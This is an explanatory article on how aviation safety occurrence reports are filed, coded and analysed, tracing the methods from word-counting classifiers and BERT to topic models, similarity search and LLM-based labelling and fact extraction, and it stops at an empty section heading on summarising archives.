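# Natural language processing of aviation safety reports: its uses, expert review and assurance

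## What happens to an aviation safety report after it is filed?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. In aviation safety, it is mainly applied to occurrence reports, which are written accounts of accidents, incidents, errors or hazards. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other workers file these reports, either voluntarily or because a rule requires it. A report has form fields for details such as the date, place and aircraft type, and a narrative in which the reporter describes the event in their own words. Airlines, air traffic services and aviation authorities receive far more narratives than their analysts can read closely, and they increasingly use NLP software to sort, label, search and summarise them.

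Most reports concern events in which no one was harmed. Authorities collect them because accidents often have precursors. For example, a crew may misread a chart and catch the error in time, weeks before another crew makes the same error and fails to catch it. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs occurrence reporting in the EU, gives this reason for looking beyond accident investigation.

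### Safety management systems

Reports feed into a safety management system (SMS), the process an aviation organisation uses to find hazards, assess and reduce risk, and check that its measures work. The international template is Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for its member states. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the amended text, which applies from 26 November 2026.

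An SMS under Annex 19 has four components, divided into twelve elements. "Safety policy, objectives and resources" covers a policy signed by the accountable executive, clear lines of responsibility, a safety manager, emergency planning and documentation. Under "safety risk management", the organisation identifies hazards, then assesses and reduces the risk from each. "Safety assurance" means measuring whether the risk controls work, managing changes that could bring new risks, and improving the SMS. "Safety promotion" covers training and communication with staff. Occurrence reports support risk management because even a single report can reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. They also support assurance, since counting a few hundred reports by type and month can show whether theـprevious year's remedy had any effect.

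ICAO's Standards reach companies through its member states, each of which must bring its own rules into line with them or notify ICAO of the difference. Annex 19 obliges states to require an SMS from operators of international commercial flights, the maintenance organisations that serve them, flight schools exposed to operational risk during training, designers and manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers, air traffic service providers, and certified aerodromes. The 2026 amendment added certified heliports, international operators of remotely piloted aircraft, and those operators' maintenance contractors. The requirement still does not cover ground handling companies, which load and refuel aircraft, though a state may extend it to them.

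In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration rule *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (2015) covers airlines, charter and commuter operators, air-tour operators and the main aircraft manufacturers. Airlines that already had a safety management system had to update it to meet the current version of the rule by 28 May 2025, and existing charter and air-tour companies have until 28 May 2027 to put one in place. Part 5 requires a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal, and a process for analysing the reports. A company whose one pilot performs every safety-related function is exempt from the reporting system.

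The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "management system" in its air operations rules where Annex 19 uses "safety management system". The rule for air operators is ORO.GEN.200. Britain's retained version, the UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.200 Management system*, requires an operator to identify hazards, evaluate them, act on the risks and verify that the action worked. Other kinds of organisation have parallel rules. According to EASA's *Safety Management System and Management System*, approved maintenance organisations have had to comply since 2 December 2024, and a company with several approvals can run one system for all of them.

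### One report, from filing to closure

In a hypothetical case, an EU airline's passenger aircraft taxis past its holding point at night and onto a runway. The controller sees it and tells an arriving aircraft to go around.

The captain has 72 hours to report the event to the airline, and the controller has 72 hours to report it to the air traffic service provider, so the two organisations receive separate accounts of the same event. Each organisation must pass the details to its authority within 72 hours of learning of the event. That authority is usually the national one, or EASA for organisations that EASA certifies.

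The airline designates staff to handle reports independently, and they enter the captain's account in a database. They code the narrative by assigning it categories from a fixed list, called a taxonomy. Here, one category would be "runway incursion". They also attach a risk classification, which the authority reviews, amends if necessary and endorses under a common European scheme. *AI and Data 4 Safety*, a 2025 presentation by Rowan Powel, EASA's head of safety data management, describes this scheme. The analyst picks a key risk area, meaning the type of accident the event could have become, and estimates the potential loss of life, which together give a severity score. A second score, for probability, depends on the barriers that stood between the event and the accident. In the invented case, the accident would have been a runway collision, perhaps involving two full aircraft, and the barrier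 that prevented it was an attentive controller.

Specialists then look for the hazard behind the event, such as a sign that crews cannot see at night, and decide whether anything needs to change. If they identify an actual or potential risk, the airline must send the authority any preliminary results of the analysis and any planned action within 30 days of the captain's report. Final results are due, in principle, within three months. An evaluation of the regulation, published on EU Monitor, found no evidence that organisations generally miss the 30-day deadline, though many in the industry considered it too short. The airline must then carry out the action, monitor whether it works, and keep its employees informed.

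EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* explains that the authority has 30 days to place the report in the European Central Repository, the EU's shared database of occurrence reports, and two months to add follow-up information. EASA does not expect the authority to investigate every event in detail. An official may close a report on receipt and look at it again if the airline's follow-up, or a second report of the same event, casts doubt on the first judgement. In the invented case, the controller's account could prompt a second look. Analysts still count closed reports with others to look for trends, and at least once a year each EU member state must publish a safety review that identifies those trends.

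Someone has to read text at nearly every step:

| Step | What someone reads, and why |
|---|---|
| Intake | The narrative, to judge whether the event is reportable or urgent and whether another report describes it too |
| Coding | The narrative, to choose categories that the boxes on the form do not supply |
| Risk classification | The narrative, to work out how the event could have ended and what prevented that; the authority's staff may read it again |
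| Investigation | The narrative, statements from other people involved, and earlier reports of similar events |
| Action and follow-up | The organisation's updates, which the authority compares with the record it already holds |
| Trend monitoring | Mostly codes and counts, with a return to the narratives when a count moves |

Simple rules can fill in some of the boxes without analysing the narrative. EASA's newer forms take details from the reporter's login, and if an operator flies only one type of aircraft, the software enters that type automatically. Powel also reports that grouping the reports by organisation sped up the work, and calls this change "simple but surprisingly effective". He cautions that the version of events may change at each stage, as first the organisation's safety staff and then the authority's data staff interpret what the reporter wrote.

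### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

The captain in the example had to report. The EU's mandatory scheme covers occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety, in four groups: the operation of aircraft, their technical condition and repair, air navigation services, and aerodromes and ground services. The duty to report applies to individuals in certain jobs, including pilots, maintenance engineers, controllers, airport safety staff and ground handlers.

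Every organisation must also run a voluntary scheme for events that the mandatory one may not capture and for anything a reporter perceives as a hazard. A pilot who finds a runway sign hard to read, but stops in time, would use the voluntary scheme. EASA tells authorities to treat reports from organisations the same way under both schemes, so an analyst's queue can include both near-collisions and complaints about worn paint.

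The United States has had a large national voluntary reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since 1976. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. United warned only its own pilots, and a report shared more widely might have prevented the accident. After the crash, the FAA wanted a system that would spread such warnings across the industry. It turned to NASA, which by its own account was independent of the bodies that enforce the rules and investigate accidents. The FAA pays for the scheme and waives penalties for many inadvertent violations to encourage reporting.

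NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, describes how ASRS processes reports. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Two of them screen each report within five working days, give it an initial category and decide how much further work it merits. ASRS keeps this broad category for every report it receives. At this stage, staff also combine multiple reports of the same event into one record. Analysts fully code only the reports they select, using the ASRS taxonomy, and may telephone the reporter during coding to clarify a point. Staff remove identifying details, check the coding, release the record to a public database and destroy the original report.

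If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, ASRS sends an alert to whoever has the power to act, because it has no such power itself. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern near Chicago whose direction differed between two charts. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting it. By the end of 2023 the programme had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Someone has to read the reports to find those that warrant an alert. The programme does not verify or validate the reports, according to a notice in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, so they are only as reliable as their writers.

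### Taxonomies and trends

Events are hard to count from free text because pilots describe the same kind of event in different words. One pilot writes that the aircraft "crossed the hold short line", another that "we ended up on the active", and a search for "runway incursion" finds neither report. Once an analyst has coded both as runway incursions, they count towards the same total. The airline can compare that total with last year's, and the authority can compare it with other airlines'.

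The most widely shared taxonomy is ICAO's Accident/Incident Data Reporting (ADREP), and the EU requires reporting databases to be compatible with it. *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (Jonk, de Vries and colleagues, 2022) uses Canadian reports that carry one or more of 27 ADREP occurrence categories, such as "bird strike" and "runway incursion", which describe what happened. It also uses 12 of the ASRS human-factors labels, such as "confusion" and "fatigue", which concern the people involved. In the invented case, the captain's report might receive "runway incursion" from ADREP and "confusion" from the ASRS labels, and choosing "confusion" takes more judgement.

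Coding errors can distort trends. Suppose an airline has 40 runway incursions in spring and 40 in summer, but a new analyst files ten of the summer ones under another heading. The chart shows a fall of a quarter, and the airline may postpone the new signs. The preamble to the European Union regulation warns that inaccurate data can produce misleading trends and direct effort to the wrong place. Even careful analysts do not always choose the same label. ICAO's 2026 amendment turned a recommendation into a Standard that obliges states to use a reporting taxonomy aligned with the standardised ones. Powel, however, suggests that software which builds categories from the narratives themselves could make taxonomies almost obsolete.

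### How many reports there are

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 90,100 in 2014 and 107,879 in 2019, then 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic cut the number of flights (NASA, 2021). By 2023 the total was back up to 106,087, or 408 per working day, and two analysts had to screen each one. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025 up to mid-year. A full year at that rate would bring about 132,000 reports, roughly a quarter more than in 2023.

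National authorities handle fewer reports, but still a considerable number. The Dutch inspectorate collected 13,802 in 2019, or about 38 a day, according to Jonk and colleagues. EASA received 18,000 in 2024, including follow-ups to earlier reports. Powel says that reporting across EASA's member states doubled in eight years, partly because of the 2014 regulation, but that staffing levels "didn't, and they won't".

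People who trust a reporting system report more, so EASA monitors reporting rates as an indicator of safety culture. A rising count therefore does not necessarily mean that flying is becoming more dangerous. A falling count is also hard to interpret. Monthly reports from the foundation's charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and the foundation could not tell whether safety had improved or participation had dropped. The contents of the reports might answer that question where the total alone cannot.

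### Classifiers, precision and recall

A text classifier takes over coding work most directly. It assigns each narrative one or more categories from the taxonomy, usually by giving each category a score between zero and one. A category counts as assigned if its score is above a set threshold.

Two measures describe how well it does. Precision is the share of the labels it assigns that are correct. Recall is the share of the reports truly in a category that it finds. In practice "correct" and "truly" mean that the program agrees with the label a human analyst chose. With TP for correct labels (true positives), FP for wrongly assigned ones (false positives) and FN for missed ones (false negatives), the formulas are:

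Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports describe runway incursions, and a classifier applies that label to 60 reports, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 75% (45 of the 60 it labeled), and its recall is 90% (45 of the 50 it should have labeled).

Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. With a stricter setting, the same classifier might label only 32 reports, 30 of them correctly. Its precision would then be 94%, but its recall would drop to 60%, leaving 20 runway incursions unlabelled. A safety office that uses the label to decide which reports a person reads first would probably prefer the looser setting, which produces 15 false alarms but misses only five incursions.

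## How does a trained classifier turn a narrative into categories?

A text classifier works on numbers, so the words of a narrative have to become numbers first. Older and newer classifiers differ mainly in how they do this. Take an invented report, typed by a captain after a late flight:

> Last leg of a 4 leg day and both of us were fatigued. Gnd clred us to taxi via A and hold short of rwy 27. I heard cross rwy 27. We were taxing over the hold line when the FO saw an acft on short final and I stopped.

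The ground controller told the crew to stop before runway 27, but the captain misheard this as an instruction to cross it. The aircraft was already passing the painted line where it should have waited when the first officer (FO) noticed another aircraft about to land. An analyst might code the report as a runway incursion, a communication breakdown and fatigue. The word "taxing" in the report should read "taxiing".

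### Counting words

One older method counts words. *Natural Language Processing for Aviation Safety Reports* (Tanguy, Tulechki and colleagues, 2016) describes a word-counting classifier for the reports of the DGAC, France's civil aviation authority. The team came from a linguistics laboratory in Toulouse and from CFH/Safety Data, a company that develops report-analysis software. They had 136,861 reports in French, each already labelled with at least one of 37 ADREP occurrence categories.

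Before counting, the software removes variation that does not matter. A set of 637 hand-written rules replaces variants such as "T/O" and "takeoff" with one standard term. The software also converts everything to lower case, strips accents and replaces every number with the same placeholder. An English version would turn "rwy 27" into "runway" plus a placeholder. Losing the runway number does no harm here, because crossing runway 27 without permission is the same kind of event as crossing runway 9 without permission.

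A stemmer then cuts off word endings, so that "cross", "crossed" and "crossing" count as one item. The software counts every stem and every run of two or three stems, then divides each count by the length of the report. "Hold" occurs twice in the captain's 50 words, so its value is 0.04. In the set-up that worked best, the French archive contained about 2.3 million different stems and runs, so each report became a list of about 2.3 million numbers, nearly all zero.

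A support vector machine (SVM) turns this list into a decision. For a given category, it multiplies each value x by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The classifier assigns the category if the score is above zero. For a simple example with invented values and plain counts, suppose the runway incursion classifier has weights of 0.5 for "hold short", 1.2 for "cross runway", 0.9 for "hold line" and −0.2 for "final", and a constant of −1.4. Each term occurs once in the captain's report, so the score is 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 1.4 = 1.0, and the classifier assigns the category.

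Each report can be pictured as a point in a space with 2.3 million dimensions, where the weights define a flat boundary. Training sets the weights so that the boundary leaves the widest gap between runway incursions and all other reports, while allowing some points to fall on the wrong side. Tanguy and colleagues trained 37 such classifiers, one per category, and each gives a separate yes-or-no answer for its category.

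*Natural Language Processing (NLP) tools for the analysis of incident and accident reports* (Pimm, Raynal and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier tool from the same company, applied to Air France reports, in which the addition is easier to follow. For each term, the tool measured how strongly past reports linked it to each category. In one report, "rebond" (bounce) had a weight of 0.59 for "hard landing", and "arrondi tardif" (levelling off late before touchdown) had 0.62. Their sum of 1.21 passed the cut-off of 0.9, so the tool suggested "hard landing". An analyst can check such a sum quickly. However, the tool weighted each term separately, whereas an SVM sets all its weights together. An SVM therefore divides the weight among terms that nearly always occur together, and it can count a term against a category.

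Word counts lose most of a sentence's structure. If the controller had cleared the crew to cross and the captain had heard "hold short", the aircraft would have stopped and there would have been no incursion, yet the report would contain almost the same words. Counting runs of two or three words captures part of the difference, since "heard cross" becomes "heard hold", but it helps little when the important words are further apart.

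### BERT and context

*A Scoping Literature Review of Natural Language Processing Application to Safety Occurrence Reports* (Ricketts, Barry and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 61 papers from aviation, construction, medicine and other industries. It found a shift from 2020 onwards towards deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Much of the aviation work uses BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a language model that Google released in 2018.

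BERT splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, using a vocabulary of about 30,000. Each token starts as a list of 768 numbers, and these lists pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention calculates how relevant each token is to the others and recomputes each token's numbers as a mix weighted by that relevance.

The captain's report contains "short" twice, once in "hold short" and once in "short final". A word counter adds both to the same total. BERT starts with nearly the same numbers for each, then adjusts them using nearby words, such as "hold" and "rwy" for one and "final" and "acft" for the other, so they end up different. *Aviation-BERT* (Chandra, Jing and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "break", which means different things when a controller is on a break and when a structure reaches its breaking point. A method that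 counts stems treats "break" and "breaking" as the same word.

To classify the whole report, the software places a special marker in front of the first word. The marker takes part in self-attention like any other token, so its 768 numbers come to depend on the entire text. Jonk and colleagues added an output layer that uses the marker's numbers to calculate one raw value, z, for each category. A sigmoid function then converts each raw value into a score between zero and one:

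p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A raw value of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, and a raw value of 2.75 becomes 0.94.

### Thresholds and multiple labels

Suppose a BERT classifier with five categories gives the captain's report the invented scores below. The threshold decides how many of them become labels.

| Category | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway incursion | 0.94 | assigned | assigned | assigned |
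| Communication breakdown | 0.62 | assigned | assigned | – |
| Fatigue | 0.55 | assigned | assigned | – |
| Confusion | 0.34 | assigned | – | – |
| Bird strike | 0.01 | – | – | – |

The middle column matches what the analyst would have chosen. At a threshold of 0.7, the report still counts as a runway incursion, but a search for fatigue would miss it. Jonk and colleagues used 0.5 for every category. In *NASP-T*, Al Machot and Al Machot (2025) tuned a separate threshold for each category on ASRS reports. An airline worried that its rosters were tiring crews could likewise set a low threshold for fatigue alone.

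The scores in the table add up to 2.46. The total can exceed one because each category has its own sigmoid, so a high score for one does not lower the others. Classifiers that must choose a single category use the softmax function instead, which forces the scores to add up to one. Softmax would turn the same raw values into 0.82 for runway incursion and only 0.06 for fatigue, although the captain states outright that the crew was fatigued.

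The number of labels per report depends on the taxonomy and on the people who apply it. In the French archive, 95% of the coded reports had one occurrence category, 4% had two and 1% had three or more. ASRS analysts assign more human-factors labels per report, because a tired pilot may also be confused.

Scoring each label independently can produce odd combinations. Al Machot and Al Machot tried to prevent this with rules such as "if engine failure, then emergency landing", which they derived partly from labels that often occur together and partly from knowledge of flight operations. During training, their program adds a penalty whenever the first label's score exceeds the second's. Under a rule that runway incursions imply communication breakdowns, the captain's report would incur a penalty of 0.94 − 0.62 = 0.32, before any weighting, and training would narrow the gap between the two scores.

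This made the output more consistent with the rules, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. For example, a crew can cross the line because a sign is unlit, without any communication breakdown, and an engine can fail before the aircraft leaves the ground. Al Machot and Al Machot also added copies of training reports with the implied label filled in, so a bad rule could train the classifier to add labels that analysts had rightly left out.

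### Training on coded reports

The weights, 110 million of them in the standard version of BERT, come from training on reports that analysts have already coded. In training, the program scores a report, compares the scores with the analyst's codes and calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the scores were. For a category the analyst assigned, the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the program's score for that category. For one the analyst left out, it is −ln(1 − p). If the analyst coded fatigue, a score of 0.55 gives a loss of 0.60, while a score of 0.95 gives a loss of only 0.05. The program then adjusts its weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to more reports.

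Rare categories are a problem because a program can keep its total loss low by never assigning them. In the French archive, 25 of the 37 categories each applied to less than 1% of the reports, and only 46 reports concerned glider towing. Al Machot and Al Machot counter this by multiplying the loss for reports that belong to a category by the ratio of reports outside it to reports inside it. For glider towing in France, that factor would be nearly 3,000, but the classifier would still have only 46 examples to learn from.

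Developers divide the coded reports into three sets. For their human-factors classifier, Jonk and colleagues used 50,755 ASRS reports to set the weights (the training set), 2,672 to choose between versions of the model (the validation set) and 5,937 to measure the chosen version's performance (the test set). Developers also choose thresholds on the validation set, because picking the threshold that gave the best result on the test reports would probably make the classifier look better than it would be on new reports. Tanguy and colleagues instead trained on 90% of their reports and tested on the remaining 10%, doing this ten times with a different tenth each time so that every report was used for testing once.

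A classifier's accuracy can also depend on which text it reads. A public ASRS record usually contains both the reporter's narrative and an analyst's short synopsis. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) point out that the analyst who writes the synopsis also assigns the report's primary problem. In their data, the median length was 19 tokens for the synopsis and 178 for the narrative, and some of their models classified reports more accurately from the synopsis. But a tool that sorts incoming reports cannot use a synopsis, because nobody has written one yet. Ihshaish and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test a classifier only on text that will exist when someone has to make the decision.

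### Abbreviations, misspellings and several languages

Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which contain few sentences like "Gnd clred us to taxi via A". Chandra and colleagues show that its standard vocabulary splits "acft" into "ac" and "ft", "rwys" into "r", "wy" and "s", and even "ATC", for air traffic control, into "at" and "c". The model then has to derive the meaning from fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Each fragment also counts toward the input limit, which Chandra and colleagues set at 256 tokens. More than 140,000 of their texts exceeded it, so they had to divide them into chunks.

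Writing styles vary within a single archive. For roughly its first two decades, ASRS stored narratives in capital letters with standard abbreviations, while later reports are in ordinary prose. Narratives also vary in length, averaging 107.5 words at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and 20.4 at its Australian counterpart, according to *Utilizing AI for Aviation Post-Accident Analysis Classification* (Nanyonga and Wild, 2025). Misspellings also cause problems, as when a stemmer reduces the captain's "taxing" to "tax" and so separates it from "taxi".

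Rules can standardize the common abbreviations. Andrade and Walsh (2023), in *SafeAeroBERT*, expanded them into full words, while Tanguy and colleagues, in a separate experiment on ASRS reports, replaced full words with the abbreviations. Either method works as long as each term ends up in one form.

The other remedy is to continue BERT's general training on aviation texts before training it to classify. This pretraining needs no coded reports. The program hides about 15% of the words and trains the model to predict them from the rest. For example, the model might have to fill the gap in "hold short of ___ 27". For Aviation-BERT, Chandra and colleagues used about 465,000 texts from ASRS and the NTSB, and added 1,926 tokens to the vocabulary so that words such as "acft" and "rwys" are not split into pieces. Afterwards the hidden word was among the model's five best guesses 74% of the time,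 compared with 56% for standard BERT. The model also treated "taxing", which occurs thousands of times in these reports as a misspelling, as "taxiing" in a sentence about aircraft on the ground, but kept its dictionary meaning in a sentence about something demanding.

Pretraining teaches a model to guess hidden words, which is a different task from coding reports, and the evidence that it helps with coding is mixed. Andrade and Walsh, at NASA, spent two months training SafeAeroBERT on about 424,000 reports, then built a separate yes-or-no classifier for each contributing factor. They report that SafeAeroBERT beat standard BERT on weather, with an accuracy of 87.1%. But 871 of the 1,000 test reports did not involve weather, so a program that always answered "no" would have been equally accurate. The result is therefore no evidence that SafeAeroBERT could recognise reports involving weather.

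Both models were trained on American reports in English, so they offer little to the DGAC, where 97% of reports are in French, though full of borrowed English terms. Air France's archive contained reports in both languages, and in 2012 Pimm and colleagues listed linking the two as future work.

### Topic models

A classifier can only assign categories that somebody has already defined. A topic model has no predefined categories, so it groups words that tend to occur in the same reports, and an analyst then decides what each group means.

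The most common version, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), rests on a deliberately crude account of how a text comes about:

1. Chance fixes the number of words.
2. Chance fixes a mix of topics for the text. The captain's report might be 60% ground movement, 30% fatigue and 10% something else.
3. For each word, chance picks a topic from that mix and then a word from that topic's own list of probabilities.

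If "hold" makes up 3% of the ground-movement topic and almost none of the others, its probability at any point in the captain's report is 0.6 × 0.03, or about 1.8%. People don't write this way, and word order has no effect on these probabilities, but the assumption lets the software work backwards from the finished reports to estimate which topic lists and mixes would best account for their words.

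Tanguy and colleagues ran LDA on 167,350 ASRS reports from 1987 to 2012 and asked for 50 topics. One of the resulting lists included "taxi", "hold", "short", "line" and "cross", and another included "duty", "night", "fatigue", "rest" and "leg". The captain's report would draw on both. The ground-movement topic largely reproduced an existing ASRS code for ground incursions, and 38 of the 50 topics likewise matched existing codes. The fatigue topic did not, and ASRS introduced a fatigue code only in 2009. For most of the period, analysts therefore had no way to code fatigue, although reporters wrote about it often enough for it to form its own topic.

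One other topic, on flight planning, was both clear to a safety expert and absent from the codes. The method therefore found only two new themes out of 50 in ASRS, an archive that is already thoroughly coded. Tanguy and colleagues thought it would be more useful where coding is poor or the taxonomy unsuitable.

The user must also choose the number of topics in advance. With ten, each topic mixed several subjects, and with 200, many were little more than lists of places. The choice of algorithm matters too. Nanyonga and Wild compared LDA with non-negative matrix factorisation, another way of extracting topics, and found that LDA produced more coherent word lists but less narrow topics.

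### Searching for similar reports

Similarity search starts from one report and looks for others like it. A safety officer who receives the captain's report might want to know whether other crews have crossed the same line.

Tanguy and colleagues describe timePlot, a search tool that compares reports by their words. It gives each word a weight, known as TF-IDF, that rises with the number of times the word occurs in the report and falls with the number of reports that contain it. In a common version of the formula, the weight is the word's count multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of reports in the archive and n the number containing the word. If 80,000 of 100,000 reports contain "aircraft", each use of it counts for only 0.22. If 1,000 contain "fatigue", each use counts for 4.6. The tool then treats each report as a list of weights and calculates the cosine of the angle between two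 lists, A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

The result is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when the reports share no words. In Pimm and colleagues' example from NTSB accident summaries, a report about a pilot who lost directional control on a snowy runway scored 0.87 against another report with both elements, but 0.46 and 0.48 against reports with only one.

timePlot plots the similar reports by date, which can reveal a trend that has no code. When powerful laser pointers became cheap in 2008, some people began shining them at approaching aircraft. The taxonomy had no category for this, but a search from one laser report showed a cluster of similar ones in recent years. At Air France, pilots complained in 2007 that a new warning system announced the aircraft's position so loudly that they could miss a clearance. The airline later added a category for the system. Pimm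 and colleagues found that the reports were already linked by their shared vocabulary, though they did the analysis years afterwards and so did not show that the tool would have alerted anyone in time. A new category also leaves older reports uncoded unless someone goes back through them, whereas a similarity search covers the whole archive at once.

Matching reports by the words they share can mislead. Some timePlot users searched for tired crews by entering words such as "fatigue" and "sleep", and got reports about metal fatigue. "Fatigue" is also ambiguous in a topic model that Jonk and colleagues built from NTSB reports, where it heads a list that continues with "propeller", "blade" and "crankshaft". Word matching also misses reports that describe the same event in different words. Newer search tools compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model calculates for a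 whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. These models also need to handle aviation shorthand. *Adapting Sentence Transformers for the Aviation Domain* (2023) describes training one mainly on automated airport information broadcasts, because they consist entirely of abbreviated text. An embedding gives users less to check than timePlot, which highlights the words that two reports share. Its developers kept the method simple partly for that reason.

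Tanguy and colleagues propose that an expert create a new category by training a classifier on the results of a rough keyword search. The expert then judges the reports closest to the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain, and the program retrains the classifier. In a simulation on bird strikes, a search for the French word for "bird" found only 44% of the relevant reports, because most reporters named the species. After ten rounds of 20 reports each, the classifier found 89%. The procedure worked much less well for confusion, which people describe in many different ways.

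Categories, topics and similarity scores leave out how the facts in a report are connected. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) makes this point about topics and classes. The captain's report gets the labels "fatigue", "communication breakdown" and "runway incursion". It would get the same labels if the crew had been well rested and a tired controller had given the wrong clearance.

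## What do large language models add to report analysis?

A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can follow instructions written in ordinary words. It produces text one token at a time, each time calculating which token is likely to come next. The classifiers described so far learned their categories from thousands of coded reports. An LLM can attempt the same job from a prompt, which is a written instruction followed by the report:

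> List every category that applies to this safety report: runway incursion, communication breakdown, fatigue, confusion, bird strike. Quote the words that support each one. If none applies, leave the list empty.

For the tired captain's report in the previous section, a good answer would list the first three categories and quote "both of us were fatigued" for the third. The safety office can add a category by adding a few words to the prompt. When people began shining lasers at aircraft, an office with such a tool could have added "laser" and rerun the whole archive without first coding any examples. The office can also use the same prompt to request facts, a summary or reasons.

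This flexibility has drawbacks. An LLM may return a category that does not exist, whereas a trained classifier can only choose from its list. An LLM also usually returns labels without scores, so the office has no threshold to lower when it wants to miss fewer reports.

### Labelling without examples

In zero-shot labelling, a large language model categorises reports from a prompt that contains no worked examples. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, tested this on about 100 accident narratives from the NTSB. They used ten categories from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), such as judgement errors and inadequate training, and many narratives had more than one correct category.

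| Model | Every code right | At least one right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% | 36% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 74% | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 18% | 88% | 52% | 69% |

The recall figures for the first two models follow from their precision and their F1, a common measure that combines precision (P) and recall (R):

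F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5-mini found most of the correct codes, but nearly two of every three codes it assigned were wrong. The "at least one right" column does not show this, because a program that assigned all ten codes to every narrative would score 100%.

The best result came when Ahmadi and colleagues went back to coded reports and trained the small Llama model on 1,000 examples, including some that GPT-5 had written to fill out the rarest categories. For each example, the model generated six answers, and its weights were adjusted towards those that scored above the group's average. An answer lost 0.25 points for every code that did not exist. Early in training these deductions reached 1.4 points, equivalent to more than five invented codes, and they later settled at about one. Checking answers against the official list would catch any remaining invented codes.

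The trained model's lead over Gemini is about six narratives, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the cheaper, faster versions of their makers' models in 2025, and much stronger models now exist, so the ranking is out of date. An office trying a newer model should still check whether it assigns too many codes.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt can help one model and hurt another. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested models on a related task, classifying traffic situations as nominal, warning or hazard. Examples raised the score of a small model, Gemma-2-9B, from 0.66 to 0.73, but lowered that of the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.79 to 0.68. An office would have to test each prompt with the model it intends to use.

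### Extracting facts, with and without retrieval

An LLM can also try to extract the connections between facts, which labels leave out. In the captain's case, it might record "misheard clearance" as a human factor, "crossed the hold line" as an event, and a causal link from the first to the second. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* tested this on 300 NTSB narratives in which three aviation reviewers had marked 467 causal links and 3,763 facts in eight categories.

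The model, SmolLM2, is very small, with 1.7 billion weights. It received instructions alone, with one worked example, or with four. In one version, the four examples were always the same. In another, the software used retrieval, which means searching a collection for relevant text and adding it to the prompt. It searched a pool of 12 worked examples and chose the four whose embeddings were closest to the new narrative's. Many retrieval systems instead fetch documents that contain facts the model needs.

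| Prompt | F1 for facts | F1 for causal links | Output in the required format | Quotations found word for word in the narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 3.7% | 0% | 9.7% | none produced |
| One example | 30.8% | 7.0% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Four fixed examples | 31.5% | 5.1% | 42.7% | 54.0% |
| Four retrieved examples | 32.3% | 4.5% | 33.3% | 59.5% |

The first example produced most of the improvement, partly because it showed the model what the output should look like. With instructions alone, software could parse only 71 of the 300 answers. Using retrieved examples instead of fixed ones raised the F1 for facts by 0.75 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. However, the model's F1 rose from 0.5% to 12.6% for the environment and fell from 16.0% to 5.4% for human factors. The retrieved examples contained more about weather and terrain and less about human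 factors than the fixed ones, but the experiment did not vary the examples' content separately, so it cannot prove that this caused the changes. An office that studies human error would still do well to check what its retrieved examples contain.

Around half of the quotations did not appear word for word in the narrative. Some may have been fair paraphrases, but an analyst who searched the report for them would find nothing. A genuine quotation can also fail to support its label. For example, "Last leg of a 4 leg day" is in the captain's report, but it is not evidence of a communication breakdown. Software can check whether a quotation is in the report, but it takes judgement to decide whether it supports the label.

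Causal links were the hardest part. Some failures were trivial, such as writing "RESULT_IN" instead of the required "RESULTS_IN", but only 82 of the 1,068 links in a valid format were correct. The task is also hard for people. Before discussing their answers, the three reviewers agreed on whether a narrative contained any causal link in only 65% of the cases compared.

Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger model with about 8 billion weights, did far better. On 35 of the narratives, it reached an F1 of 46% for facts with instructions alone, against 3% for SmolLM2. With one example, it reached 51% for facts and 35% for causal links. Retrieval did not improve either figure. Qwen3-8B is itself small by current standards, so the SmolLM2 results are weak evidence of what the best models can extract. The study also describes how Xiang and colleagues used LLMs to build a map of causes from 343 NTSB reports.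 In a check of 50 reports, about 95% of the causes their models listed were correct. That figure measures precision, so it does not account for causes the models missed.

### Summarising a whole archive

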